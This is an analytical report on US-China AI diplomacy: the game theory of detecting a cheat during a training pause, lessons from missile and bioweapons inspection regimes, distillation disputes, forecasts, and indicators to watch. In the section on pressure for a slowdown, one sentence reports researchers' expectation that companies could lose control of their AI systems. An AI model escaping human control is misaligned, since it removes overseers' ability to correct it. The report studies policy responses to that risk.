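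Cheating may also offer a bigger gain than it did with most weapons. If a lead of a few months in AI let one country build better AI faster than its rival, the lead might become permanent. In the worked example, raising the gain from cheating from 10 to 30 rules out a deal that had been possible. Nobody knows whether a short lead would be decisive, but a government that thinks it might be has a stronger reason to cheat.

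To enforce an agreement on training, inspectors also have to catch a banned run while it is under way, perhaps within a few weeks. Once the model is finished, its owner can hide copies anywhere, and no inspector could confirm that every copy was gone. A country that discovers a banned missile, by contrast, can still build a defence or demand that the owner destroy it.

In *Agreements Have a Clock*, Gan (2026) calculates how quickly inspectors would have to act under a pause in AI development. In the example, a leading country and a follower six months behind both stop improving their models. If the follower secretly restarts at the beginning of the pause, it needs 12 months to catch up. Because both countries keep installing chips, catching up takes 8.6 months if the follower restarts after a year and 5.7 months if it restarts after two. An inspection system that finds cheating within ten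 months would therefore be fast enough at first but too slow a year later.

Gan finds that about a 32 percent chance of catching a cheat in time is enough to deter cheating. This figure comes from payoffs of 2.5 for cooperating, 3.2 for getting away with cheating and 1 for an open race, which is also the payoff for cheating and being caught. Cheating stops being worthwhile once the chance of detection reaches (3.2 − 2.5) ÷ (3.2 − 1), or 0.32. At that rate, a government that cheated anyway would still succeed about two times in three, which would worry most defence ministries.

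Keeping the same chance of detection requires more monitoring as the time to respond shrinks. In Gan's example, the pause becomes too expensive to sustain after about 19 months, or nearly 32 months if the cost of monitoring is halved. A follower with as much compute as the leader would catch up in 4.4 months instead of 12 and would have to be monitored about 2.7 times as much from the start. An agreement would therefore be easiest to police when one country was well behind, which is also when the leader would have least reason to sign.

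The payoffs are illustrative, and two simplifications affect the result in opposite ways. Gan counts only the money and effort that monitoring takes, not the secrets it exposes, so the real limit could come sooner. But the example treats being overtaken during the pause as a strategic defeat. In Gan's simulation, a leader that waits out a 36-month pause while the follower cheats still reaches the most advanced stage of AI first, because it does research much faster. If only that final stage mattered, the follower would gain little by cheating.

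Whether governments accept inspection also depends on how much they fear AI itself. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) predicted that states would put up with less burden from verification for AI than for nuclear weapons, because AI security was a low priority, but noted that this could change. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) considers arms control for AI in general unlikely to succeed. It argues that an agreement not to build AI that surpasses humans has better prospects, because a race to build such AI would be self-defeating, and that this agreement could survive an imperfect balance between openness and secrecy. The worked example supports this. If a government believes that secretly winning the race would endanger its own country, its gain from cheating might fall from 10 to 5. The probability of detection would then need to be only 1 ÷ 7, or about 0.14,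 and even a loss of 8p from exposed secrets would be about 1.1.

### The missile treaty of 1987

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty is the best example of rivals accepting intrusive inspection. It banned American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres, and the two countries destroyed 2,692 of them, according to the Arms Control Association's *The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty at a Glance*. Of these, 1,846 were Soviet. In the first three years, 129 American inspection teams watched the destruction of missiles and equipment, and 64 American teams escorted Soviet inspectors doing the same, according to the Federation of American Scientists.

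The two sides had nearly failed to agree on the inspections. In the early 1980s the United States proposed visits to any missile-related site at any time, but the Soviet Union rejected this as spying. When Moscow became more willing to accept inspections, American officials realised that Soviet inspectors would have the same rights in the United States and could study stealth technology and radar. Some called the American plan the "Fruit Loops" proposal, because it would have let Soviet inspectors into a breakfast cereal factory. The CIA suggested having no on-site inspections.

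The hardest problem was a factory in Votkinsk, in the Urals, which had made the SS-20, a missile the INF Treaty banned, and was still making the SS-25, a longer-range missile the treaty allowed. *A Status Report on INF Inspections*, from the National Academies Press, explains that the two looked very similar from the outside. If inspectors had opened every container, the Americans would have learned far more about the SS-25 than Moscow would accept. American engineers therefore built an X-ray scanner, called CargoScan, for the factory gate. The two missiles had identical first stages but second stages of different sizes, so the scanner could identify a banned missile while the container stayed shut.

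From July 1988, up to 30 American inspectors lived outside the gates of the Votkinsk plant, and the same number of Soviet inspectors lived outside a plant in Magna, Utah, according to FAS. Soviet officials later complained that the scanner's images showed several centimetres more of the missile than the rules allowed.

Soviet fears had also changed. When the leadership discussed inspections of its conventional forces in August 1986, the head of the general staff warned that the Americans would "see all that shame", meaning weak and disorganised divisions in Europe. According to Coe and Vaynman, his political superiors overruled him because they had concluded that inspections would embarrass the generals without changing the balance of power. Much secrecy protects officials rather than countries, and a leader who wants an agreement can sometimes give up that kind of secrecy with little harm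 to the country.

The inspections ended on schedule on 1 June 2001, although the ban continued, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty*. In 2014 the United States publicly accused Russia of testing a banned cruise missile, which Russia denied. Washington also complained that China, which had never joined the treaty, was free to build such missiles and had built many. The United States left the treaty in August 2019. Longer inspections might not have saved it, since they covered declared sites and Russia could have built the missile elsewhere. Five years passed between the accusation and the withdrawal, which would be far too slow for AI if a rival could catch up in one year.

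CargoScan is a good model for AI inspection, and the devices that would give inspectors only hashes of a data centre's traffic follow the same principle. In other ways, the missile agreement was easier to verify than an AI agreement would be. The missiles came from a few military factories and had no civilian use, whereas a data centre may do commercial, scientific and military work on the same day. Inspectors could watch workers destroy a missile and know it was gone. The United States and the Soviet Union also kept thousands of other nuclear weapons, so a few hidden SS-20s would not have decided a war. An AI agreement would limit the technology that each government thinks might be decisive.

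### The biological weapons ban

A government that has just discovered large-scale cheating may still fear inspectors more than further cheating. The Biological Weapons Convention, opened for signature in 1972, bans developing, producing and stockpiling biological weapons but has no inspections. The Soviet Union signed it and then secretly built an enormous weapons programme. When the scale of that programme became known in the early 1990s, the United States had a strong reason to demand inspections. It did not, mainly to protect its own biodefence work, according to a history by Milton Leitenberg and Raymond Zilinskas that Coe and Vaynman cite.

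Negotiators tried to add inspections to the Biological Weapons Convention during the 1990s, but the effort failed in 2001. Daley mentions disputes over commercial secrets, export controls and biodefence. In 2022 the members put verification back on the agenda, ending what an Italian ambassador called a 21-year deadlock (CBW Events). The working group they created holds its tenth session in Geneva from 7 to 11 December 2026 (UNODA, *Biological Weapons Convention Working Group on the Strengthening of the Convention*) and is due to send its recommendations to a review conference in 2027 (Nuclear Threat Initiative, *Risky Business*).

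Biology is hard to inspect for the same reasons as AI. A fermenter can make beer, vaccines or a weapon, and the building around it is full of trade secrets. Vaynman and Tristan Volpe assess technologies by how easily an outsider can tell military from civilian use, and by how widely armies and businesses use them. Inspectors need more access when military use is hard to recognise, but if the technology is also widely used, that access will show them things they shouldn't see. Vaynman and Volpe place technologies with both problems, including large general-purpose AI models, in a "dead zone" for arms control, according to CISAC's *Dual Use Deception*.

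Training is a partial exception. Daley places large computing clusters somewhere between missiles and biological weapons because they are visible industrial sites. For now, a frontier training run is too big to fit in an ordinary building, unlike a secret biological laboratory. If training runs keep shrinking, this difference will shrink too, and an AI agreement could start out resembling the missile treaty and come to resemble the biological weapons ban within a few years.

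The comparison with the biological weapons ban is too hopeful in one respect. Most countries have kept that ban without inspectors, probably because most armies saw little use for weapons that might infect their own soldiers. The United States had already given up its biological weapons in 1969. Neither Washington nor Beijing wants to give up advanced AI, so an AI limit without inspections would be much harder to maintain.

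### Whether trust has to come first

Many diplomats would say that two governments this suspicious of each other need to build trust before they can discuss inspectors. Xi's call in September for the two countries not to "guard against each other" suggests a similar view. This view has some merit, because a government that expects the worst will interpret delays as cheating and questions as spying.

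Coe and Vaynman argue that inspection replaces trust. If one side would detect cheating quickly and could respond, the other would not benefit from cheating, so its honesty would not matter. Waiting for trust before accepting inspection would also be a mistake, because governments that trusted each other completely would have little need for inspectors.

Vaynman goes further in *Enemies in Agreement*, arguing that uncertainty about a rival's intentions can help produce an agreement. She counts about 225 arms control agreements since 1713 and asks when rivals make them. A government that is 90 percent sure its rival would cheat won't negotiate, she argues, but if political change in the rival country lowers that to 50 percent, an agreement with strong inspections becomes worth the risk. In September 1987, Ronald Reagan's advisers met with him to settle the remaining questions about verifying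 the missile treaty, and argued over whether the new Soviet leaders really meant to cooperate. They had not resolved that disagreement when the two countries signed the treaty three months later.

If Vaynman is right, a working group on AI would only have to make American and Chinese officials less certain of each other's bad faith, which is much easier than making them trust each other. Her argument also implies that officials who remain sure the other country would cheat will see no point in negotiating.

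Inspection still requires some trust. The inspected country must believe that the inspectors will not steal its secrets and that their equipment does only what its makers claim. Coe and Vaynman suggest a neutral monitoring body that reports only whether each side is complying, but both sides would have to believe that the body was honest and that the other's spies had not infiltrated it, as the CIA infiltrated inspections in Iraq. Inspectors can also confirm only that a country is complying now, and a later leader could expel them and start training immediately.

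Some of this narrower trust can come from working on the equipment together. An international group of scientists spent two decades testing ways to detect nuclear explosions, and negotiators later used many of its ideas in the treaty banning all nuclear tests. AI is moving too fast for two decades of preparation, so Daley recommends short rounds of testing, possibly unofficial at first, to measure what each device detects and what it leaks. American and Chinese engineers could begin by attacking the same device on a test bench, where neither country's secrets are at risk.

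## How likely each outcome is

Neither government has publicly asked for inspectors, or even for engineers from both countries to test the same device. Each could get most of what it has asked for without inspections or joint tests.

### What Washington wants and refuses

Treasury Secretary Bessent has asked for much the same things since May. He wants China to warn the United States about serious AI incidents, including AI-assisted cyberattacks, and he wants both countries to keep powerful models away from criminals and terrorists. Fudan University's *Xi-Trump Meeting Recalibrates China–U.S. AI Competition and Cooperation* (2026), by three of its research assistants, argues that this shifts attention from the two countries' rivalry to a threat they share. These measures also impose very little on either government's own AI programme, which probably explains why the two governments agreed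 so quickly. Bessent proposed the alert system to Chinese officials in Manhattan on Sunday 20 September, as Stanciuc reported, and both governments had published the agreement by the following Saturday.

Bessent also wants the United States to stay ahead. In May he said the country could discuss AI with China because "we are in the lead", and that it would put "U.S. best practices and U.S. values" into AI models and "roll those out to the world". By November he sounded more modest, telling his New York audience that "our interests will not always coincide" (*US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China*, 2026). The dialogue he described included no commitment to slow AI development. In September, Trump had said he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership (*US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026).

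On 19 November Trump told APEC leaders in Shenzhen that AI had "some bad elements" that needed careful management, but that "we oppose any form of robust regulation", according to IANS's *Trump opposes AI curbs at APEC, acknowledges risks* (2026). Taken literally, this rules out a verified agreement, because nobody would send inspectors to enforce a deliberately weak rule. His objection evidently does not extend to export rules, since his administration had restricted Chinese companies' access to rented chips only days earlier, according to Business Standard's *Trump warns against robust regulations that would 'stifle' AI industry* (2026).

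Trump may not feel bound by his Shenzhen speech. In May he told reporters that chip controls "didn't come up" with Xi, then that they "did come up" and that "something could happen on that". The speech is therefore poor evidence of what he might sign in 2027, but better evidence of what his officials will draft for Miami. Few of them will spend December writing inspection rules that he has just rejected in public.

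### What Beijing wants and refuses

China wants to help write the rules for AI. At a conference in Shanghai on 17 July, Xi called for shared governance rules and technical standards (EconoTimes, *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination*, 2026). China's earlier proposals include the Global AI Governance Initiative, which Xi announced in 2023, and a world AI cooperation organisation, proposed in 2025. Cai Cuihong of Fudan argues that AI governance must include developing countries and cannot become a closed club of a few powers (*China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*).

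The Trump administration dislikes international bodies, so a bilateral deal suits it better than a global one. Sandia National Laboratories' *Challenges and Opportunities for US China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2025) found that the US and Chinese governments disagreed about the role of the United Nations and about the values that AI rules should reflect. Neither disagreement has to prevent a bilateral agreement. Beijing could describe it as the first step towards global rules even if Washington rejected that description, much as they used different names for the same dialogue in September.

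China also wants relief from American controls, but not on just any terms. The Fudan analysis is not official policy, but it gives reasons that officials rarely state. Sending chips through an American laboratory raises fears of tampering, and the 25 percent payment looks like an American charge on China's computing. The analysis concludes that Beijing is unlikely to accept "conditional approval" as a substitute for fair market access. Chinese AI chips made up more than 41 percent of shipments within China in 2025, so Beijing can be somewhat selective.

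The two governments' fears overlap most on hacking. In DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved*, Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society Policy Institute describes how China reacted to Mythos, a model with formidable hacking abilities that Anthropic released to only a limited group. Officials first treated it as hype or an excuse to shut China out, then began to worry that American companies would build such models, keep Chinese users away from them and leave Chinese networks exposed. Lee thinks this worry gives Beijing a real reason to support rules on misuse and crisis communication.

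In the same forum, Paul Triolo suggested that Washington consider extending a "protective umbrella" to China for defensive uses of these models. For example, the US might help China find flaws in its power stations without giving it the model. That could interest Beijing more than another batch of H200s, but a list of those flaws could also be used to attack the stations, so Beijing would have to trust the Americans who drew it up.

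### The dispute over copied models

American officials accuse Chinese companies of building their models partly by distillation, which means training one model on the answers of another. A developer sends a strong model a great many questions, stores the replies and trains a cheaper model to imitate them, all without needing the strong model's weights. Companies routinely distill their own models, and the practice is not in itself illegal, but OpenAI and Anthropic forbid customers from distilling their models to build competing ones.

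In April the White House science office accused Chinese actors of "industrial-scale campaigns" to distil American models, according to *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026). The office said they deliberately strip out the safety protections, but it did not accuse the Chinese government of endorsing the practice. The Next Web reported that on 8 September three US security agencies named six companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba.

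Chinese officials responded at talks in July that distillation is a standard technique, Reuters reported in November. An unnamed US official told Reuters that Washington considers distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several. The Chinese response is true but incomplete, because a standard technique can still violate a company's terms of service. The American claim is harder to judge, because a finished model contains no record of where its training data came from.

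This dispute has not stopped the talks so far. The security agencies made their accusation 12 days before Bessent proposed the alert system, and the Chinese officials still came. But the dispute would complicate a verified agreement. Imitating a model takes far less computing than training the original, so a limit on training runs would not stop most distillation, and Washington would probably want a separate rule against it. To enforce that rule, inspectors would have to examine training data, which is among companies' most closely guarded secrets.

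### What forecasters have said

Metaculus collects probability estimates from volunteers, and Manifold lets people bet play money. None of their questions exactly matches any of the three outcomes. The closest to a verified agreement is a Metaculus question about limiting frontier AI. A broader Metaculus question is *Will the US and China be party to any AI regulation treaty* (2024), which is included in its collection *Forecasting AI Futures*. A third, *Will any AI regulation treaty that controls or monitors AI development*, covers only whether the two countries will sign. The Manifold markets are *Will China and the US become AI partners in 2026?* and *Will there be an international moratorium on frontier AGI development*. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that matches or exceeds human abilities.

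| Question, with the platform's wording in quotation marks | Platform and date of the figure | Chance |
|---|---|---|
| "US and China reach an agreement to limit frontier AI development before 2029?" | Metaculus, June 2026 | 9% |
| Whether the two countries will "be party to any AI regulation treaty that controls or monitors AI development" | Metaculus, October 2024 | 20% by 2030, 30% by 2035, 37% by 2040 |
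| The same | Metaculus, July 2025 | 19% by 2030, 30% by 2035, 40% by 2040 |
| The same | Metaculus, August 2025 | 16% by 2030, 25% by 2035 |
| Whether "any AI regulation treaty that controls or monitors AI development" will "be signed by the US and China" | Metaculus, January 2025 | 35% by 2030, 59% by 2035, 71% by 2040 |
| "Will China and the US become AI partners in 2026?", through the "removal of chips sanction or a co-developed LLM" | Manifold, May 2026 | 16% |
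| "Will there be an international moratorium on frontier AGI development by EOY 2033?" | Manifold, March 2026 | 23% |

The 9 percent is the most useful figure, although it dates from before the September summit and Trump's speech in Shenzhen. The wording covers limits on development and doesn't require verification, so an unverified promise to limit training might count. The figure is still not quite an upper limit for a verified agreement, because a verified agreement on safety tests might not count if it didn't limit development.

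The forecasts for signing a treaty and being party to one differ partly because a treaty the president signs doesn't take effect unless the Senate approves it by a two-thirds majority. But only 19 people had forecast the signing question, so a few optimists could account for much of the difference. The fall from 20 to 16 percent in the estimate for 2030 is also too small to interpret.

Manifold's chip question can resolve yes only if the United States lifts controls on its best current chips or companies from the two countries jointly develop a large language model. Exceptions for older chips do not count, so selling more H200s probably would not either. The 16 percent estimate from May is now far too high, because Congress is about to ban sales of Blackwell-class chips and less than a month is left in the year.

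Other questions are more directly about the talks, but they drew so little trading that their odds are almost uninformative. Manifold's *US-China Track 1 AI dialogue commits to shared AI safety benchmark* showed a 25 percent chance that the official dialogue would produce a joint commitment to a specific safety benchmark or evaluation framework by the end of 2027. Nobody had traded on it, and the automated system that wrote the question put the chance at 7 percent. Struct's *Will Trump announce a US-China AI safety channel* attracted seven traders and $72 in May. *Mantic Monday*, a blog post about prediction markets, complains that the big markets may lack the questions that important disagreements depend on, such as what effect selling American chips to China would have.

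There appears to be no published probability that the incident channel will work, that China will give a civilian-use pledge in return for chips, or that the two countries will accept inspections. The Forecasting Research Institute's survey *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* asked experts how likely a major government was to restrict the release of an AI model, but a government can do that without any agreement.

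### What specialists expect

Specialists who follow the talks have mostly given opinions without numbers. The Fudan authors wrote on 25 May that conditions for comprehensive AI cooperation "remain limited" in the near term. They expected working-level contacts to continue until the September summit, and those contacts did continue. They also expected phased technical talks on chips rather than a single broad relaxation of controls.

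Lee was sceptical about chips in May. She wrote that earlier offers of the H200 had been "effectively dead on arrival" because Beijing delayed purchases while officials argued over whether to rely on American technology. She suggested watching how many chips arrive to see whether China's security officials or its advocates of faster development were winning. The reports of H200s waiting in Hong Kong suggest that the security officials were ahead by November.

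Asia Society's *Can the United States and China Find a New Equilibrium*, from early 2026, described a major agreement on trade and technology as unlikely. Trump had sidelined officials who wanted strict export controls but seemed to accept that the United States should keep its lead in computing power. In a collection from CISS, Tsinghua University's security research centre, Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua wrote that lack of trust and the difficulty of verification hindered cooperation on military AI. He advised starting with less sensitive subjects and deepening existing statements of principle before attempting technical cooperation between the armed forces.

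The main change since those judgments is that the dialogue now exists. After Shenzhen, analysts quoted in CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) still thought new chip curbs, an unfinished tariff deal and changing politics in Washington could test the improvement in relations. These specialists broadly agree that the talks can go on and that ambitious results are unlikely. Their agreement is limited evidence, because most of them read the same official statements and none has seen the negotiating drafts.

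### Pressure for a verified slowdown

Some of the strongest pressure for a more ambitious agreement comes from people who build AI. On 28 July more than 1,100 employees of AI companies published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools that could "deliberately pace" automated AI development, in which AI systems do much of the work of building their successors. The Center for American Progress, a US think tank, argued that the letter should "seize the attention of policymakers in both countries".

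Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, called for a slowdown in September and proposed legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026). The legislation would require frontier developers to assess their models' risks, accept outside testing and host evaluators, and would let the government block risky training. A company would wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before letting a much stronger model help build the next one. Amodei opposes a general pause.

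Axios reported in December that David Sacks had called the November plan "regulatory capture", which is when companies shape regulation to suit themselves, usually because they can afford to comply and smaller competitors can't. Sacks stopped being the White House's AI chief in March but still co-chairs Trump's council of science advisers. His suspicion is reasonable, since Anthropic might well gain from such rules, but it doesn't show that the rules would be bad. It also applies less well to the letter, whose main request is for tools that do not yet work.

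Amodei's waiting period also shows why an American slowdown would soon lead to demands on China. A company that built two much stronger models a year and waited 60 to 90 days each time would have to do research without its newest model for four to six months of the year. It would fall behind by less than that, because its research would continue with older models. But Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said in January that the leading Chinese models were "only a matter of months behind", so the company would want proof that its Chinese competitors were waiting too.

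That proof would be hard to get, because the rule concerns what a model does inside the company. Evaluators stationed in American laboratories could watch for violations, but China would need evaluators of its own, and each country would need a reason to trust the other's evaluators. The letter's request for tools is much easier to grant. The US government could pay for verification research without regulating any company or signing anything with China, so Trump seems most likely to accept this part of the programme.

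A slowdown could also win support from people who don't share its advocates' worst fears. Scher and colleagues want a halt mainly because they expect companies to lose control of their AI systems, but they note it would also reduce the risk of mass unemployment and misuse. If many people lose their jobs to AI, politicians may ask for a slowdown even if they haven't thought about loss of control.

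### Whether a working group leads to inspection

MacCarthy and Schonander, who want only an exchange of methods, still think mutual understandings might come out of the dialogue. The R Street Institute, a US think tank, worries that they might. Its paper *AI Dialogue with China* supports talking but warns against a drift towards enforceable limits, and points out that the Washington Naval Treaty and the Biological Weapons Convention both began as talks. The comparison is weak because neither treaty grew out of an exchange of best practices. The naval conference of 1921 met to limit warships, and the American secretary of state opened it by listing ships to scrap. Diplomats at the Biological Weapons Convention talks were also negotiating a ban from the start.

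The main risk is that a working group could meet for years without preparing for verification. To help with verification, its members would have to agree on how to count training operations, what a safety test must contain and who may run it. They would also need the backing of institutions with both expertise and authority, which Asia Society finds missing in both Washington and Beijing.

Unofficial meetings could do some of this work sooner. Ruwitch (2026), in *When Trump and Xi meet they will discuss AI*, describes a network of think-tank and university dialogues in which American and Chinese experts already discuss the dangers of AI and possible responses. People who do not represent their governments can explore ideas that officials would have to reject. This process is most likely to fail later, when somebody has to persuade a minister that an idea is worth using.

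The Carnegie Endowment thinks the two sides could use technical exchanges to discuss how to organise the teams that try to make a model misbehave, but should not share the prompts those teams use to extract sensitive data or specialist biological knowledge. An inspector checking a safety test would eventually need more information than such exchanges would provide. A working group can therefore prepare the definitions and some of the equipment, but the two countries' leaders would still have to decide how much their laboratories reveal.

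### Whether chips can pay for inspection

In principle, the United States could offer China chips in exchange for accepting inspectors. Because China has been turning H200s away, the best remaining US offer is easier access to rented chips abroad. If the United States gave that up for a civilian-use pledge it could hardly check, it would have little left to offer in exchange for inspections.

The US could ease the rule on rented chips for one Chinese company at a time, after inspectors from both countries had completed a trial visit to a data centre in each country. If the second visit failed, the US would stop there. Granting a general exemption before talks about inspection would remove the reason to hold those talks.

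Beijing might reject even the better sequence, because exchanging chips for inspection is a form of "conditional approval", which the Fudan paper predicts China will refuse. Chinese officials would find it much easier to admit inspectors to Guizhou if Chinese inspectors were also visiting Virginia. But the bargain would then be a small verified agreement that also covers chips, and it would face the same objections in Washington as a large one.

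Exporting more chips to China would also narrow the American lead, which would make a later agreement harder to police but give Washington more reason to want one. Neither effect would matter much at 100,000 chips.

*US-China trade talks should pave way for AI safety treaty* proposes a different link between trade and safety. The two countries would sign a treaty now, but it would restrict AI only when models came close to causing global threats. Delaying the restrictions, the most painful part, would make signing easier. The governments would still have to build the inspection system before the danger arrived, and they would be tempted to argue about whether it had. The owner of a model that can help design a dangerous virus will also be reluctant to stop using it.

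### What a serious incident would do

An AI incident could lead the two governments to cooperate or to end the talks, depending mostly on whom they blame. If criminals used AI to shut down hospitals in both countries, each government would want information from the other and neither would have to apologise. If a similar attack hit only American hospitals and investigators traced it to a Chinese army unit, the Justice Department would probably bring charges and Beijing might suspend the dialogue, as it did with the cybersecurity group in 2014.

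A frightening demonstration may be enough to move leaders, even if it causes no damage. Lee says Mythos changed Chinese officials' minds, and Bessent credits the Kimi data leak with a similar effect. *How long will reaching a risk awareness moment and CHARTS* considers whether a "risk awareness moment" could come to both countries early enough for an agreement to still reduce the danger. A shock has to be large enough to move leaders while still leaving them something to protect.

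After the Cuban missile crisis ended in October 1962, the American and Soviet governments agreed on a hotline the next June and a partial nuclear test ban that summer. Both agreements were fast by diplomatic standards, and neither needed inspectors. This precedent suggests that after a bad AI incident, leaders would probably first seek something they could announce within months, such as a better warning channel or a promise not to release certain models. They could agree on a verified limit that quickly only if engineers had already finished the tools to verify it.

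### A rough ranking

Over the next year, the talks will most likely continue with some kind of incident channel. Both governments have agreed to one, it requires little of them, and it already fits each side's fears. The channel is more likely to exist mainly in a fact sheet than to have trained staff, an agreed form and regular test messages.

The next most likely outcome is that the talks lapse quietly. The governments have published no further date for the AI dialogue, its American side depends heavily on one cabinet secretary, and the trade truce expires on 10 January. For some months, a lapse can be hard to tell apart from the outcome ranked above it, because officials rarely announce that they have stopped meeting.

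A chip exemption in return for a real Chinese pledge is less likely than either. Washington could easily allow more chip sales without a pledge, since it has done so already. A bargain requires chips that Beijing wants and Trump is free to offer, and at present few chips meet both conditions.

A verified limit on frontier training is the least likely outcome over the next year, because the verification tools are unfinished and Trump has rejected strong rules. An agreement that covers only safety tests could come sooner.

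By the early 2030s, a verified agreement could become more likely than chip export exemptions. American chips will be worth less to China as its own factories improve, while verification tools should get better if someone funds them. A new president will also take office in January 2029. This longer forecast is much less certain, partly because large training runs are the easiest thing to verify, and better algorithms may have made them less important by then.

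### Signs to watch

The first sign will come within days, at the G20 summit in Miami. Sources told Patrick (2026) in July that Washington had cut back the G20 agenda and saw the summit largely as a setting for the two presidents to meet (*G20 summit in Miami perfect 'backdrop for Trump-Xi meeting'*). A friendly meeting would therefore show very little about the AI talks. It would be more informative if both governments then published the same wording on AI and that wording included something new.

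| Outcome | Evidence that it is becoming more likely | Evidence against |
|---|---|---|
| Working group and incident channel | Both governments name the offices and duty staff, exchange a test message and publish a date for a session in 2027 | Miami passes without a date, or the delegations still include nobody who tests models |
| Chip exemption for civilian-use pledges | BIS eases the rule on rented chips or raises the H200 cap, and a Chinese government text contains a civilian-use promise | Congress passes the Blackwell ban, or H200s stay in Hong Kong |
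| Verified agreement | Engineers from both countries test the same monitoring device with official support, or the governments exchange lists of data centres | Officials keep verification off the agenda while companies' training methods change |
| Talks lapse | The trade truce expires without an extension, or one side postpones a session after criminal charges or new sanctions | Officials meet on schedule during a serious quarrel |

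Chip deliveries are a better sign than new American licences, because Beijing may not let the chips in. A joint verification test would be encouraging even if it failed, because engineers would learn what to fix. If one country ran a successful demonstration alone, the other would still not know whether to trust it. The best evidence that the incident channel works would be a warning sent during a dispute over Taiwan or trade, when Beijing has usually stopped answering the phone.
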